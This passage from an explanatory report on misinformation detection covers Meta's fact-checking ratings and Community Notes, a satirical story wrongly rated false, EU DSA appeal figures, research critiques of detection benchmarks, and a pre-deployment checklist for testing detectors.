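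A text-only detector has no signals about readers' reactions. It also has fewer labels than fact-checkers, who can rate a post False, Altered, Partly false, Missing context, Satire or True. Meta sharply reduces the reach of posts rated False or Altered and reduces it less for those rated Partly false. For posts rated Missing context, it mostly adds information from fact-checkers. A detector that outputs only "false" doesn't give Meta enough information to choose among these responses.

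The Missing context rating covers many misleading headlines. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* defines it as content that implies a false claim without directly stating it, and includes statistics chosen to suggest a wrong conclusion. The headline about lead in the city's tap water would probably qualify. Facebook once had a rating that fit even more closely, called "False Headline". The fact-checking site Lead Stories lists that rating among those it could use, in an undated notice written about a month after it joined the programme.

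After a fact-checker rates something, Meta's software searches for identical or nearly identical posts and adds the fact-checkers' notice to those as well. It generally doesn't add the notice to posts that make a similar claim in other words, because a small change of wording can make a false claim true. Matching copies is much easier than judging an unfamiliar article, and it lets one human decision cover many posts.

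In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The replacement, Community Notes, also relies on users, who write notes that add context to posts. A note appears only if people from both political sides agree on it. After a year and a half in the US, Meta counted more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, or about one published note for every 28 contributors, as Mündges reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026). Meta also reported that more than 200 million people in the US saw a note in July 2026, which measures reach but not how many false posts went without a note.

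*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) gives one estimate of the gap. Notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Coverage could be quite different on Meta's other two platforms or for posts debunked by other websites.

On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, considers notes an inadequate replacement because they often rely on fact-checkers' work. The article comes from the news agency AFP, which has a stake in the outcome because it is paid to take part in the fact-checking programme.

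### A satirical story rated false

On 1 March 2018, the American satirical site The Babylon Bee published "CNN Purchases Industrial-Sized Washing Machine To Spin News Before Publication". The fact-checking site Snopes debunked the story the same day. Facebook then sent The Babylon Bee's founder, Adam Ford, a message that named Snopes as the source of the dispute and warned that repeat offenders would lose reach and advertising income (The Washington Times, 2018). People who tried to share the story also received warnings, according to Poynter (2018).

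People, not a classifier, judged this story. Snopes's staff decided to check it, and Facebook applied its penalties for false news based on their verdict. Facebook removed the flag the next day and called the rating a mistake.

Snopes was telling readers whether CNN had bought a washing machine, while Facebook needed to know whether the publisher deserved a penalty. David Mikkelson, the founder of Snopes, told Poynter that the site checks whatever readers ask about, however obvious the joke, and that several had asked about this one. He said that Facebook's tool gave fact-checkers no way to label a story as satire, so the correct answer for Snopes's readers was the wrong basis for Facebook's decision. A perfect detector of untrue statements would have caused the same problem.

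Under Meta's current rules, fact-checkers can use the Satire rating for irony or exaggeration that a reasonable person might not immediately recognise. Meta does not add a warning label to posts with this rating or reduce their reach, though on Facebook it shows the fact-checkers' article with them.

The fact-checkers still have to decide what counts as satire. Under Lead Stories' *Satire Policy*, an untrue story counts as satire only if it is funny, it mocks or criticises someone or something, and a reasonable person could recognise it as a joke. A disclaimer is not compulsory, but it helps if readers can see it without scrolling or clicking. A disclaimer hidden in the footer can count as a sign of deception. Lead Stories generally checks a satirical story only if enough people seem to believe it, and it often looks at the comments to judge this. If another site copies a satirical article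 and presents it as real, Lead Stories rates the copy False.

To follow this policy, a detector would need the page layout, the site's description of itself and the readers' comments as well as the article. The rule on copies is also hard to reconcile with Meta's search for identical posts, because if a fact-checker rated a stolen copy False, a search based only on wording would also find the original joke. Meta's description of the programme does not cover that case.

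Publishers can appeal to Lead Stories by email. The site will change a rating if the publisher makes the satire clearer, for example by moving a disclaimer to the top of the page.

### Appeals under EU law

In the European Union, users have a legal right to appeal decisions such as removing or downranking a post. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to run an internal complaints system for these appeals. Platforms are therefore accountable for downranking too, even though users may find it harder to notice than removal.

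The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through these systems and that platforms reversed almost 50 million, or 30%. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blogger's tally of the platforms' own reports, gives a higher rate of 39% for the second half of 2025 (17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints). The tally is a weaker source than the Commission's figure because it includes partial reversals and three companies dominate the total.

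The 30% reversal rate covers only decisions that people appealed, so the error rate for all moderation decisions may differ. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, but many who have one never do. The figures also cover every kind of decision, and it is unknown what share concerned news or were made by a classifier. Still, they show that wrong decisions are common enough for an organisation to need a working appeals process from the first day.

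Users who lose an internal appeal can go to one of eleven certified independent dispute bodies. All are free for users, while the platform pays whether it wins or loses, according to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (2026). They argue that the fees reward the number of cases instead of the quality of the decisions, and they want an empirical study of the effect. One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026. Courthouse News reports that independent reviewers frequently overturned platforms' decisions, including some about misinformation. The centre also found that platforms had left up posts that broke their own rules.

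A right to appeal does little good if people cannot find the form. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to simplify reporting and appeals on Facebook and Instagram. Users will reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

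### Do researchers study the problem that platforms have?

For *SoK*, Xiao and Mayer read 248 well-cited papers on automated misinformation detection from 2009 to 2024, and analysed the methods of 87 in detail. They concluded that the detection tasks in research often differ from those that online services face. Every method they reviewed for classifying whole articles relied on a proxy such as style, sentiment or topic, and few methods of any kind checked facts.

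The testing was just as far from live use. Of the papers on articles, 42% trained a classifier on one or more chosen stories, such as the 2016 election, and tested it on other texts about the same stories. Fewer than 10% of all the methods were tested on current data, and fewer than 5% in real time. The few real-time tests found steep drops in performance. Two of them tested detectors for whole websites, which probably did worse because most real websites carry no news, unlike those in the training data.

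The classifier that Xiao and Mayer tried on Reuters and New York Times stories was 99.5% accurate on ISOT, the collection it was trained on. On the reports about the war in Syria, it was 52.1% accurate, slightly below the 53% it would have scored by labelling every report true. The Syrian labels are doubtful, which may explain part of that failure.

Some of the critique needs updating. The review left a fuller discussion of large language models to later work, and those models have since done better than trained detectors on several unfamiliar collections. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova quote the review and agree that benchmark scores overstate live performance, but they mostly blame the datasets, which is why they built misinfo-general. They also defend judging articles one at a time, because a rating of the publisher doesn't help if the publisher is new, ambiguous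 or changing.

A better benchmark addresses the criticism of how detectors are tested, but only part of the criticism of the task they are given. Programs tested on Misinfo-general still have to infer from an article's text whether its publisher has a bad rating, whereas a platform has to decide whether to act on a particular article, often before anyone has established the facts. Xiao and Mayer found no paper that specifically targeted insinuation or leading questions, which can mislead people without any false sentences.

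They recommend more research on systems that combine software with people, in which software finds urgent cases and copies of posts that people have already judged. Meta's programme outside the US works in much the same way. They also suggest asking, before building a tool, which signal it will really detect and whether someone could deliberately evade it. They found only one article study that tested evasion, and in it the accuracy of a detector based on writing style fell from over 80% to about 50%.

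### A check before deployment

An organisation can run most of the following check with a few thousand labelled articles and the detector it plans to use.

1. **Write down the scope.** State the languages, genres, publishers and period that the detector covers, what its labels mean, and what will happen to a flagged article. Decide how to treat satire at this stage. Texts outside the scope, including web pages that aren't news, should not reach the detector.
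2. **Measure errors by genre.** Use articles from the organisation's own feed and report recall and the false-positive rate separately for hard news, entertainment, satire and any other common genre. Then put those rates into the precision formula with the estimated share of false news. A claim of very few false positives takes a lot of evidence: to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.18%, a tester needs about 1,700 honest articles without a single wrong flag.
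3. **Hold out publishers.** Test on outlets that supplied no training articles, and include small, local and new ones that are honest. If the labels came from publisher ratings, have people label part of this test set article by article.
4. **Cut the inputs.** Run the truncation test, and send the detector some cookie notices and error pages to find out what it does with them.
5. **Plan the human review.** Estimate the number of flags, divide it by what the reviewers can handle, and set the threshold or the abstention rule accordingly. Reviewers need the source, the date and the original page, and they should give a first opinion before they see the detector's score.
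6. **Tell publishers and let them appeal.** Record who or what made each decision, so that the organisation can later separate the software's mistakes from the reviewers'.
7. **Monitor both kinds of error.** Set in advance the error rate at which someone will switch the detector off.

The seventh step is difficult because missed articles are harder to find than wrong flags. A reviewer can get a fair estimate of precision by checking 200 flagged articles. But in the illustrative feed, the 93,500 articles that pass include 400 false ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about four. That is too few to measure recall, though a sudden jump to 15 would be a clear warning. Appeals don't help find missed articles, because people don't appeal against false articles that stay up.

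Monitoring should also track the detector's inputs. A rise in the share of very short texts may mean that a scraper has broken, and a rise in flags for one genre may mean that the genre has grown. New publishers deserve particular attention because even an accurate list of bad outlets goes out of date. *SoK* cites a survey of 283 misinformation sites with a median lifespan of four years.

In misinfo-general, a changed mix of outlets seemed to do more harm than the passing of time, so retraining when new outlets appear matters more than retraining on a fixed schedule. Reviewers' decisions are the obvious source of new training data, but they cover only articles that the old detector flagged. A detector trained on them alone would get no examples of what the old one missed, so the training set should also include the random sample of passed articles. The new version needs the same tests as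 the old one, since even a change of random seed can alter its behaviour on unfamiliar news.

Developers can publish the results in a model card, a short document describing a model's purpose, tests and limits. A useful card for the ISOT detector of Kishi and colleagues would give its poor scores on Kaggle and FakeNewsNet beside its near-perfect score on ISOT. It would also identify Reuters as the only source of reliable training articles and list satire, misleading headlines and cut-off articles as untested. If a card gives only a score from a random split, the organisation has to find this other information itself before letting the detector act on articles.
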